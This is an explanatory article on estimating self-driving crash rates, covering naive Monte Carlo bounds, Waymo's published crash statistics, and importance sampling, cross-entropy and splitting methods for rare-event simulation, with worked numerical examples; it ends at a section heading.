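# Estimating the safety of self-driving policies by accelerated sampling and off-policy evaluation

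## What is estimated, and why counting crashes takes so long

A self-driving vehicle runs on software that uses cameras, radar and other sensors to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate. Developers replace this software often, and before a new version carries passengers they want to know how frequently it will crash. Driving it and counting crashes can take months or years to give an informative answer, because any version good enough to consider crashes very rarely. By then, the developers have moved on to another version. Engineers and statisticians have two main ways around this problem. *Accelerated sampling* puts the software through dangerous situations far more often than it would meet them on the road, usually in simulation, and then corrects the result for their increased frequency. *Off-policy evaluation* uses driving already done by a person or an older version of the software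 to infer how the new version would have performed.

### The event rate

A *policy* is the rule, usually software, that turns what a vehicle observes into what it does. The *target policy* is the one whose safety is being estimated. A *scenario* is a short stretch of driving with its road, other road users and their starting states, such as ten seconds approaching a junction with a cyclist on the right. The *scenario distribution* p gives the frequency p(x) of each scenario x in the driving that the estimate should describe.

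Let r(x) be the probability that the target policy crashes in scenario x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the cyclist may or may not swerve after the scenario begins. The *event rate* μ is the average of r over the scenario distribution:

μ = Σ p(x) r(x) = E_p[r(x)]

This is a rate per scenario. Dividing it by the average scenario length in miles gives a rate per mile. The event can also be something other than a crash, such as hard braking or blocking a junction, as long as its definition stays fixed.

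It is hard to keep the definition of a crash rate fixed across comparisons. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives an example from US statistics for 2022. Police reports covered about 5.9 million crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts how many of its own vehicles crash has to compare itself with the second figure, because comparing itself with the first would make it look much worse than it is.

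The rate usually also includes crashes that someone else caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Including such crashes is probably right, since a policy that brakes abruptly makes them more likely, but μ then depends on the surrounding traffic as well as the policy.

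The event rate also depends on where the driving happens. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A policy's event rate is therefore defined only for a particular distribution of scenarios.

### Naive Monte Carlo and the 3/n rule

The simplest way to estimate μ is *naive Monte Carlo*, which samples n scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, runs the policy in each, counts the events k, and reports k/n. Driving on public roads amounts to the same procedure, with ordinary traffic supplying the scenarios.

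The estimate k/n is correct on average. Its standard error is √(μ(1−μ)/n), and dividing by μ gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(nμ) for small μ. Since nμ is the expected number of events, the precision depends almost entirely on how many events occur. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 events. If one scenario in a million ends in a crash, that means about 100 million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result that naive Monte Carlo needs on the order of 1/(pε²) runs to estimate an event's probability p with relative accuracy ε. A policy ten times safer therefore takes ten times as long to measure with the same relative accuracy.

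Often the count k is zero, which makes the estimate k/n zero too. That estimate is not credible, but the result does give an upper bound on the true rate μ. The probability of seeing no events in n independent runs is (1−μ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nμ), which falls to 5% when nμ is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. Zero events in n runs therefore put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million runs without a crash would support the claim that the crash rate is at most one in a million, but would not distinguish that rate from one in a hundred million.

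In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road testing and derived the figure the field still quotes. US traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles establish R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. This is the 3/n rule in another notation. Solving for n at the 2013 death rate and 95% confidence gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

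That lower bound assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, so the requirements shrink in proportion, to 3.9 million injury-free miles for the lower bound and 161 million miles for the 20% comparison. Kalra and Paddock point out that even these numbers are optimistic, because the calculations assume the human rate is known exactly, when it is an estimate and changes from year to year.

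### What the largest published record can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of this comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. The rates in the table below are Waymo's own. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's published differences and the formula for the relative standard error.

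| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, approximate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 7% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 11% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58% |

The record shows that the fleet's rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments are well below the benchmark, and it gives fairly precise estimates of both. The serious-injury rate is also well below the benchmark, but the estimate is much less precise. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes where Waymo had about three, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. But three events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, a fourteenfold range. The count could also rise, since Waymo classifies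 these crashes from police reports and leaves a case out of the category until it has obtained the report.

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but the 3/n rule gives a weaker bound in cities with fewer miles. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, the rate is bounded below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin, with 21.1 million miles, the bound is 0.14, too close to the benchmark of 0.17 to rely on. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35 and the benchmark is 0.22, so Waymo's rate there could still be higher than that of human drivers.

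Waymo does not report a separate fatality rate because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies to miles without a death, and federal crash reports include at least one. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, whose driver fled. A rate that includes every crash, regardless of fault, includes this one. A single death raises the 95% upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles over 271.3 million miles. The national human rate of 1.09 is below that bound. It is also an imperfect comparison because it mixes motorways, country roads and motorcycles with city driving.

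Outside research partly confirms the results for less severe outcomes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the US car insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the miles date from 2021 to 2024, that injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, and that the robotaxis' overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. The injury figure is reassuringly close to Waymo's own 82%, but the Austin figure shows that a pooled rate can combine quite different local rates.

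### Why each release reopens the question

All of these figures combine several software versions. Waymo pools its releases deliberately, because splitting the miles among them would leave too few events for each version. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but it doesn't tell a developer whether the version ready this week is safer than the last one. An update that improves lane changes may make the car worse at junctions, and the older version's miles include none of the new version's crashes.

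Chen, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo (2026) describe the resulting delay in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. If a reliable measurement takes k days of road driving and reveals a fault, the engineers correct the fault and then wait another k days to see whether the correction worked. Several teams are changing different parts of the software at the same time, and k is typically much longer than it takes to write a change.

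Waymo's published totals give a rough estimate of k. The fleet had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and it added about 50 million miles in three months, or some 4 million a week. If every car ran the new release from the first day, which is a generous assumption, collecting 100 injury crashes at 0.67 per million miles would take about 150 million miles, or 37 weeks. Detecting a 20% improvement over that rate, using Kalra and Paddock's formula and error rates, would take about 185 million miles, or 46 weeks. Collecting 100 serious-injury crashes at the current rate would take more than forty years.

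Showing that a release is safer than human drivers is much quicker. Fourteen million miles without a serious-injury crash, less than a month of driving, would put its rate below the human benchmark of 0.21. But a company whose current software is already far below that benchmark learns little from showing this again. It needs to compare each new release with the previous one, and as releases improve, the crashes that could reveal a difference become rarer.

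Crashes are also harder to count at first because brand-new software drives with a human safety operator in the car, as Chen and colleagues note. The operator takes over when a crash seems imminent, so the developer has to work out afterwards whether the crash would have happened.

### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Nothing obliges a tester to draw scenarios at their natural frequency. Suppose the tester draws them from another distribution q, the *sampling distribution*, under which dangerous scenarios are common. The fraction of runs that end in a crash will then be far too high. To correct it, the tester multiplies each event by an *importance weight*, the probability of the scenario under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the one sampled from:

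w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

With y equal to 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of w(x)y over the n runs. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly the rate wanted, because q cancels:

E_q[w(x) y] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · r(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) = μ

Suppose close cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, make up 0.1% of scenarios, 1% of them end in a crash, and no other scenario does. The crash rate is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one crash in 100,000 scenarios, and naive Monte Carlo needs about 10 million runs for a relative standard error of 10%. If the tester instead draws cut-ins half the time, each cut-in carries a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other scenario a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The crashes contribute 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and dividing by 20,000 gives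 the correct rate of one in 100,000. The relative standard error is again about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs.

The cancellation in the formula works only where q(x) is above zero. The *support condition* is the requirement that anything contributing to the true rate must also be able to occur in the sampled data. In the example so far, a tester who sampled only cut-ins would satisfy it. But suppose one in a million of the other scenarios also ends in a crash. The true rate is then about 1.1 in 100,000, while the cut-ins-only estimate settles at 1.0 in 100,000 however many runs the tester does, and the tester can't detect the error from the output.

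Drawing cut-ins only half the time avoids that bias, but the extra crashes still increase the variance. A sample of 20,000 runs has about a 1% chance of including one. If it does, that crash's weight of 1.998 equals the combined weight of 999 cut-in crashes, and the estimate jumps to about eleven times its previous value. Including this possibility in the variance reduces the advantage over naive Monte Carlo from a factor of 500 to between five and six. The factor of 500 relied on the assumption that the tester knew where all the crashes were.

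*Effective sample size* is a warning light for this trouble. It is the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and the usual formula is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For a rare-event rate, the effective sample size is most useful when computed over only the observed events. A hundred cut-in crashes with equal, much smaller weights than 1.998 have an effective sample size of 100. Adding one crash of weight 1.998 lowers it to 1.2, because that crash then determines nearly the whole estimate. The effective sample size can't reveal this problem until the heavy crash appears in the sample. The central design problem of accelerated sampling is choosing q so that such surprises are unlikely.

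### Road miles, recorded logs and simulation

An estimate can use data from road miles, recorded logs or simulation. Road miles driven by the target policy itself require the fewest assumptions, because the vehicle, the traffic and the consequences are all real. Apart from missing reports, the only serious difficulty is that there are too few of these miles.

Driving logs are plentiful, but they were recorded while a different policy was driving. This *behaviour policy* may be a human driver or an earlier release. A log shows only what followed from the behaviour policy's actions, so if the target policy would have braked where the behaviour policy did not, the log doesn't show what would have happened after braking. Off-policy evaluation also deals with this by weighting, using the probabilities of the actions under the target and behaviour policies in place of p and q.

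In simulation, the target policy drives and a computer model works out the consequences of its actions. The scenarios may come from logs. Chen and colleagues describe a store of tens of millions of recorded miles, from which Waymo selects between tens of thousands and a few million miles for the new software to drive virtually. O'Kelly and colleagues instead fitted a model of human driving to recorded highway traffic and drew new scenarios from the model. Simulations can run orders of magnitude faster than real time, and simulated cars can be allowed to crash.

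Simulated cars can also crash, or avoid crashing, for reasons that don't exist on a real road. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated car that stays stuck behind a stopped robotaxi when a real driver would have steered around it, and they rely on human reviewers to discard such events. The difference that remains between the simulated and real event rates, for the same policy and scenario distribution, is *simulator bias*, and more runs don't reduce it. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV recommends weighted sampling of dangerous cases, but cautions that the resulting bound on the failure probability holds only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and the assumed operating distribution is appropriate.

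## Sampling dangerous scenarios more often and weighting them back

In the cut-in example, the tester knew in advance which scenarios were dangerous and could draw them more often. With a real policy, the tester has to find the dangerous scenarios by running simulations, and then choose a sampling distribution q that gives a precise estimate. This is easiest when a fixed list of numbers describes each scenario. For a cut-in, the list might hold the other car's speed, the gap it leaves and how quickly that gap is closing. The tester draws these numbers once, at the start, and they determine everything that happens afterwards. The result r(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

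### The zero-variance distribution

Importance weights make the estimate correct on average for any q that meets the support condition. The choice of q affects only the variance, which for a single run is

Var = E_q[w(x)² y] − μ² = Σ p(x)² r(x) / q(x) − μ²

One choice of q brings this to zero:

q*(x) = p(x) r(x) / μ

This *zero-variance distribution* contains only the scenarios that end in a crash, in the same proportions as on the road. Every run ends in a crash with weight p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so a single run gives the exact crash rate.

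Testers can't use q* directly, because its formula contains μ, the rate they want to find. Drawing from q* would also require knowing which scenarios crash. But the formula does show that a good q concentrates on crashes while keeping common crashes more frequent than rare ones.

If the outcome still depends on chance after the scenario starts, so that r(x) lies between 0 and 1, the best q is proportional to p(x)√r(x). Even with this q, the variance stays above zero, because two runs of the same scenario can end differently.

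### A worked example with a braking car

Let x be the severity with which the car ahead brakes, measured so that x has a standard normal distribution. Suppose the target policy crashes whenever x exceeds 4. The crash probability is then 3.17 in 100,000, and naive Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

Here q* is the part of the bell curve above 4, scaled up so that its total probability is 1. The curve falls so steeply there that about 89% of crashes have x between 4 and 4.5. A simple imitation of q* is a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same spread as before. Half of its draws end in a crash, and the weight of a draw is the ratio of the two bell curves:

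w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

A crash at x = 4 has a weight of about 0.0003, and harsher braking has a smaller weight still. Working out the integral gives

E_q[w² y] = e¹⁶ · P(Z > 8) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

where Z is standard normal. Subtracting μ², about 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance of 4.52 × 10⁻⁹ per run. The variance under naive Monte Carlo is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about 7,000 times as large. The tester now needs about 450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

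Moving the mean further out, to 8, makes practically every run a crash but reduces the variance by less than a factor of three. Only about one draw in 5,000 falls between 4 and 4.5, where most real crashes happen. A crash at x = 4 has a weight of 1 and one at x = 8 has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a handful of draws. A sampler that produces many crashes isn't necessarily a good one. This matters for the published results below, because some are crash counts and others are variance measurements.

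### The cross-entropy method

With one parameter it is easy to see where q should go. With several, the tester needs a search procedure, and the usual one in the driving literature is the *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein proposed in the late 1990s. It starts from a family of distributions q_θ, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and looks for the member closest to q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

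D(q* ‖ q_θ) = Σ q*(x) log[q*(x) / q_θ(x)]

Only the term containing log q_θ(x) depends on θ, so minimising D is the same as maximising Σ q*(x) log q_θ(x). Substituting the formula for q* turns this into (1/μ) Σ p(x) r(x) log q_θ(x). The unknown μ is now a constant multiplier, which has no effect on which θ is best, and the tester can ignore it. The remaining sum is an average over scenarios, and weighted runs can estimate it. The tester therefore chooses the θ that maximises

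Σ wᵢ yᵢ log q_θ(xᵢ)

over the runs already done. For a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the answer is the weighted average of x over the runs that crashed.

This works only if some runs crashed. In the braking example, a thousand runs at natural frequency have a 3% chance of including a crash. So the method starts with an event milder than a crash and makes it stricter, using a score for how dangerous each run was. A common score is the smallest *time-to-collision* in the run, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed.

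1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current q_θ and run the policy in each.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst tenth. The mildest of them sets the current threshold. If the threshold is already more severe than a crash, use the crash itself as the threshold.
3. Refit θ to the kept runs, using their importance weights.
4. Draw a new batch from the refitted distribution and repeat until the threshold has reached the crash and θ has settled.
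5. Fix q_θ, draw a fresh sample from it, and compute the weighted crash rate.

In the braking example, with batches large enough to ignore random error, the first batch has mean 0 and its worst tenth begins at x = 1.28. Refitting to those runs moves the mean to 1.75. The worst tenth of the second batch begins at 3.04, and refitting moves the mean to 3.32. About a quarter of the third batch crashes, so the crash becomes the threshold and the mean moves to 4.23. This is slightly above the 4 chosen by hand, but the variance is almost identical. With 1,000 runs in each batch, the search takes 3,000 runs and the final estimate takes another 450. The total is about 900 times fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo needs, compared with 7,000 times fewer if only the final estimate is counted.

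### Lane changes in Michigan

The studies that first applied this method to driving date from 2016 to 2019, and the software they tested is now old. The studies are still useful because they report how much the method helped and, in most cases, how much computation the search required.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) uses 403,581 lane changes that 98 cars with cameras recorded ahead of them in a University of Michigan project. In 173,692 of these, the gap to the other car was closing. Zhao and colleagues described each scenario by the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap, and the time-to-collision. They fitted distributions to the reciprocals of the gap and the time-to-collision, so that the dangerous values lay in the tail. They assumed that the other car held its speed once the scenario began. The policy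 they tested was a simple model combining adaptive cruise control with emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo.

They report that their method needs 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving. For crashes, they compare 47.1 million miles of natural driving with 4,020 simulated miles. Much of this reduction comes from skipping uneventful miles rather than from importance sampling, as their figures for *conflicts* show. They define a conflict as the automated car entering a zone around the car cutting in, which is far more common than a crash. Importance sampling reached the required precision in 364 runs, compared with 5,900 for naive simulation, a 16-fold reduction. The reduction in miles was 2,770-fold. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the few seconds around each lane change, which naive simulation could also do.

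The search also found different sampling distributions for different events. For conflicts, it made small gaps more common and left the time-to-collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it mainly changed the time-to-collision, because the simulated emergency brake responds to it. A sampler tuned to one event can therefore work poorly for a different event, or for a new release with different weaknesses.

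This approach fits a single smooth curve to both ordinary and dangerous lane changes. Most of the data come from ordinary ones, which therefore determine the fit, so the curve may be badly wrong in the tail. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by dividing the range of each variable into pieces and fitting a separate distribution to each. The cross-entropy search can then change both the shape of each piece and the share of samples drawn from it. The paper suggests a minimum share of, for instance, 1%, because the share of a piece with no crashes in one batch would otherwise fall to zero and stay there, violating the support condition.

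For crashes, the piecewise version needed an average of 7,840 runs to reach the same precision, compared with 12,320 for the single-curve version and an estimated 55 million for naive Monte Carlo. These counts exclude the search, which took 24,000 runs for the piecewise version and 30,000 for the single-curve version. With the search included, naive Monte Carlo would still need about 1,700 times as many runs as the piecewise version.

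### From three parameters to several hundred

The gains are far smaller in O'Kelly and colleagues' 2018 experiments, which put a complete driving policy among five other cars on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of California motorway. Each scenario had about 500 parameters, including each car's starting position, angle and speed. Of these, 404 were coefficients of the neural network that modelled human driving and controlled the other cars. Changing them changed how aggressively those cars drove.

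The dangerous event was a time-to-collision below a small fraction of a second. The cross-entropy sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many such events as naive sampling. It learned to generate scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. For a policy that steered by lidar, a laser range-finder, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, with larger reductions for rarer events.

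Extra parameters do harm because the search has to fit all of them, including those that make no difference. Return to the braking car, and suppose that braking severity is one of d independent standard normal parameters, the only one that affects whether the policy crashes. The search has correctly moved its mean to 4. The means of the others should stay at 0, but the search estimates them by averaging a limited number of kept runs, m, which leaves each one wrong by about 1/√m. An unnecessary shift of size δ in one parameter multiplies E_q[w² y] by e^(δ²). All the shifts together multiply it by about

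e^((d − 1)/m)

With 50 kept runs, the variance increases by 4% for three parameters and more than 20,000-fold for 500. With 500 parameters, the sampler that previously had 7,000 times less variance than naive Monte Carlo has nearly four times as much, even though it locates the dangerous scenarios perfectly.

In their best setting, O'Kelly and colleagues kept the worst 50 of 5,000 runs (1%) in each round. To keep the weights stable, they blended each new fit with the previous one and limited how far the sampler could move. For example, the mean of each network coefficient could shift by at most 0.01. These limits also prevent the sampler from getting close to q*, which rules out a large gain.

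The computation used by the search also matters more when the gain is small, and the table below includes it. The last two columns for O'Kelly and colleagues are rough calculations from their published estimates and standard errors.

| Experiment | Search runs | Estimation runs | Naive runs for the same precision | Naive runs per run used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car, one parameter | 3,000 | 450 | 3.2 million | 900 |
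| Zhao and colleagues, conflicts | 1,000 to 3,000 | 364 | 5,900 | 2 to 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, crashes, piecewise | 24,000 | 7,840 | 55 million | 1,700 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, lidar policy | 500,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | 0.3 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, camera policy | 20,000 | 50,000 | 180,000 to 340,000 | 2.5 to 5 |

For the lidar policy, naive sampling would have taken less computing time. This comparison is a little unfair, since O'Kelly and colleagues were using that policy to tune the method and then ran a much shorter search on the camera policy, whose simulations were about 15 times slower. Still, it shows that finding "2 to 20 times as many rare events" does not reduce computing time by the same factor.

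A developer can spread the work of building a sampler over several releases by reusing it. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the support condition holds for each release, but its variance may be much higher if a new release crashes in scenarios that the old one handled well.

### OpenPilot and a different kind of search

A year later, part of the same group used a different search method to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Their scenarios again had five other cars on a motorway, but the weather also varied. Each run lasted up to ten seconds.

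In place of the cross-entropy method they used *multilevel splitting*, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are ever stricter limits on the time-to-collision, then

P(failure) = P(below L₁) × P(below L₂, given below L₁) × …

The procedure might split a probability of one in 10,000 into four steps of one in ten, each of which takes few runs to estimate. At each step, it discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and makes small random changes to the copies, using a rule that keeps the scenarios in their natural proportions. This doesn't require guessing the shape of the dangerous region, and it uses no importance weights, which can become unstable. In theory, the relative variance grows only with log(1/μ), whereas for naive Monte Carlo it grows with 1/μ.

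Norden and colleagues then trained a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that can represent irregular probability distributions, on the failures they had found, and used it as q for a final weighted estimate. For the rarer events, that estimate's variance was about 100 times lower than naive Monte Carlo's. The comparison is fair because they gave naive Monte Carlo as many runs as the search and final estimate combined.

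Splitting alone did less well, with a reduction of up to tenfold. Naive sampling was more efficient than splitting for events with a probability above about one in a thousand, so it may well be the better choice early in development, when a policy still fails often.

The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs, or one in 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. This shouldn't be taken as OpenPilot's crash rate, because a failure meant a time-to-collision below 0.1 seconds, which includes some near misses, and the simulated car lacked both the radar that most OpenPilot cars carry and the driver-monitoring system. Many failures occurred in heavy rain or when low sun blinded the camera. In one of the sun-glare crashes, the vision software correctly reported that the position of the car ahead was uncertain, but the planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into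 the car.

### Importance sampling against active sampling

Like cross-entropy and splitting, another family of methods learns from earlier runs, but it also predicts the outcomes of runs that haven't happened yet. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) describes how these methods train a *surrogate*, a low-compute statistical model of the policy's performance, choose each new simulation to improve it, and then compute the accident rate from the surrogate. This can save many runs, but any error in the surrogate directly affects the estimated rate.

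*Active sampling* uses a prediction model to decide which scenarios to run, but calculates the result from the actual outcomes, with weights. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) compared it with importance sampling in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*. They took 44 reconstructed rear-end crashes from Volvo's accident database and varied how long the following driver looked away from the road and how hard that driver braked, which gave 1,005 combinations for each crash. Running all of them with and without an automatic emergency braking system took 88,440 simulations. From this complete set they knew the correct result, so they could measure each method's error directly, over 200 repetitions.

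Their importance sampling used fixed probabilities. The better of two versions favoured combinations that were both likely and, judging by the glance, the braking and the highest possible impact speed, likely to be severe. Active sampling trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the runs so far and used its predictions to set the probabilities for the next batch. Scenario i received a sampling probability proportional to

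pᵢ √( cᵢ [ (ŷᵢ − μ̂)² + σ² ] )

where pᵢ is how often the scenario occurs, cᵢ the predicted chance of a crash without the braking system, ŷᵢ the predicted benefit of the system, μ̂ the current estimate of the average benefit, and σ the typical error of the predictions. The σ² term matters because it keeps the method from neglecting a scenario merely because the model expects it to be average.

Without additions, active sampling was more accurate than importance sampling, except in small samples, where they were about equal. Fixed importance sampling did about as well as active sampling when either of two simple additions was used. The first was *stratification*, which here meant sampling from each of the 44 crashes separately so that none dominated. The second was a logical rule for skipping unnecessary simulations. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds avoids the crash,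 then so does one who looks away for one second and brakes just as hard, so the shorter glance doesn't need to be simulated. The rule also reduced active sampling's error by 32% to 89% at 6,000 simulations, depending on the outcome measured.

So the machine learning may not be worth the trouble for a tester who understands the scenarios well. It is less clear how far this applies to driverless cars. About 38.5% of the simulations without emergency braking ended in a crash, so they did not test whether the methods can find rare failures. The methods also estimated the average benefit of the braking system, not a crash rate. In addition, the logical rule depends on danger rising steadily with each parameter. That is reasonable for a distracted driver, but a learned driving policy may handle a close cut-in well and a slightly wider one badly.

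### Whether many parameters are still a problem

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners report using techniques similar to subset simulation, which is closely related to multilevel splitting. They name scenario spaces with many parameters as a key limitation, as O'Kelly and colleagues did eight years earlier. Cross-entropy estimates also become more unstable when failures fall into several separate regions, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025).

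Fitting fewer parameters may help. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026), a mathematical paper that does not deal with driving, uses the fact that very rare events tend to happen in nearly the same way each time, close to a single most likely point. In the braking example, that point is x = 4. A sampler built around this point needs to move only in its direction and can leave the irrelevant parameters unchanged, which avoids the accumulated errors that made the 500-parameter sampler above fail. The paper claims that this gives provably accurate estimates in high dimensions. To apply the idea to a driving policy, one would have to find the most likely crash by trial and error in a simulator, and a policy that fails both in low sun and in heavy rain has more than one such point.

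Longer scenarios make the problem worse if the other drivers keep making decisions throughout, because each decision is another quantity to draw. If five other cars each make ten decisions a second, a one-minute scenario has 3,000 such quantities.

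## Making the surrounding traffic more dangerous step by step

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the car changing lanes would hold its speed once the scenario began, which let them describe the whole encounter with three numbers. Real drivers keep reacting to each other and to the tested car. To represent this, a simulator advances in short steps, such as a tenth of a second or a second. At each step it draws an action for every other car from probabilities that depend on the positions and speeds of all the cars. A tester can change these probabilities partway through a run, as a dangerous situation develops, but the importance weight then has to account for every change.

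### The weight becomes a product

Let sₖ be the state at step k, meaning the positions and speeds of all the cars, and let uₖ be the actions the other cars take. Natural traffic draws these actions with probability p(uₖ | sₖ), and the tester's altered traffic draws them with probability q(uₖ | sₖ). The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the weight is a product too:

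w = ∏ p(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

In a given state, the target policy takes each action with the same probability in both kinds of traffic. These probabilities cancel when the tester calculates the weight, so the tester can do this without knowing how the policy works.

A product of many ratios can vary enormously even when each ratio is close to 1. Suppose that at each step a neighbouring car either keeps its course, with probability 0.9, or drifts towards the tested car, with probability 0.1. The tester samples these actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is then 1.125 for keeping course and 0.5 for drifting. Its average under the altered traffic is 1, and the average of its square is

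0.8 × 1.125² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 1.0625

With an average squared weight of 1.0625 per step, a single step reduces the effective sample size by about 6%. Over 80 independent steps, or eight seconds of driving at ten steps a second, the average squared weight grows to 1.0625⁸⁰, or about 128, and the effective sample size falls by the same factor. Ten thousand runs are then equivalent to about 78 equally weighted runs.

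A typical run in this example has 16 drifts and a weight of about 0.03. The average weight stays at 1 only because of a few runs with unusually few drifts. About 1.3% of runs have eight or fewer drifts, and they account for nearly 60% of the total weight.

If the drifts caused the crashes, this would matter less, because the crashes would have small weights. But if a crash depends on a single manoeuvre, the other 79 ratios only add noise, which multiplies the average squared weight of the crashes by about 120. The irrelevant parameters in O'Kelly and colleagues' scenarios add noise in the same way.

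The tester can limit the variance by leaving the traffic unchanged at most steps. At steps where q equals p, the ratio is exactly 1 and adds nothing to the variance. If the tester alters only four of the 80 steps, the average squared weight is 1.0625⁴, or about 1.27, and ten thousand runs have an effective sample size of about 7,850.

### Which moments to alter

The zero-variance distribution has a step-by-step form that shows where alterations are worth making. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in a crash, and v(s, u) the same probability after the other cars have taken action u. The ideal sampler is

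q*(u | s) = p(u | s) · v(s, u) / v(s)

The ideal sampler multiplies each action's probability by the factor by which that action changes the chance of a crash. Suppose the chance of a crash is currently 1 in 10,000, entirely because the car in the next lane might cut in. It does so with probability 0.001, and a tenth of cut-ins end in a crash. The cut-in's sampling probability is then 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1, so the sampler makes the car cut in every time, and the ratio of the original probability to the sampling probability is 0.001.

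Each step's ratio is the crash probability before the action divided by the crash probability after it. If every run starts from the same state and only the other cars' actions are random, multiplying the ratios cancels each step's "after" probability with the next step's "before" probability. For a run that ends in a crash, this leaves the crash probability at the start divided by the probability at the end, which is 1. Every crash therefore has a weight equal to the crash rate, as it should under the zero-variance distribution.

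When nothing the other cars can do would change the crash probability, v(s, u) equals v(s), and the ideal sampler keeps the natural probabilities. Most moments on a road are like this or nearly so. Testers don't know v, so they have to approximate it, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do so.

### The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment

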